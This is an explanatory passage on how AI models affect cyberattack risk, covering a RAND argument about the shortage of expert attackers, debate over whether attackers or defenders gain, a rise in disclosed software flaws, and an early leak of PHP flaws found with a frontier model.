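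In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026), writing for RAND, argues that a shortage of expert attackers has done the most to keep cyberattacks from having strategic effects, and that AI will relieve it. Cheap models would help relieve the shortage only if they had expert skill. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) says researchers are increasingly worried about cheaper models, even though frontier models get most of the attention.

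People who study AI-assisted cyberattacks disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, think AI favours attackers and compare the situation to the first weeks of COVID. The recent incidents they list include the theft of $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and several thefts of passwords and keys, but also a Microsoft outage and an American flight stoppage caused by a router upgrade, neither of which they call an attack. Experts quoted in CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) think familiar security measures can control most of the danger. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), which covers research from around the Black Hat security conference in August, gives them some support. It describes attacks that are faster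 and more numerous but use the same methods as before.

Defenders have used the new models. In June 2026 major organisations published about 1,550 serious software flaws, according to Epoch AI (2026), more than three times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic and OpenAI had started programmes to find flaws before attackers did. Publishing a flaw lets defenders repair it, but it also lets attackers learn what to try against anyone who hasn't.

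The flaws that researchers found in the programming language PHP in October show how little time this can leave. According to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), several groups found them using GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, and planned to release the repair before announcing them, but the secret got out more than six hours early. Dan Lorenc, who decided to ship repaired versions ahead of schedule, wrote that one of the original researchers had warned his team only that something was coming in PHP. The team found the same flaw that night. An attacker with similar tools and the same hint might have found it too, and could then have attacked any website that hadn't yet installed the repair.
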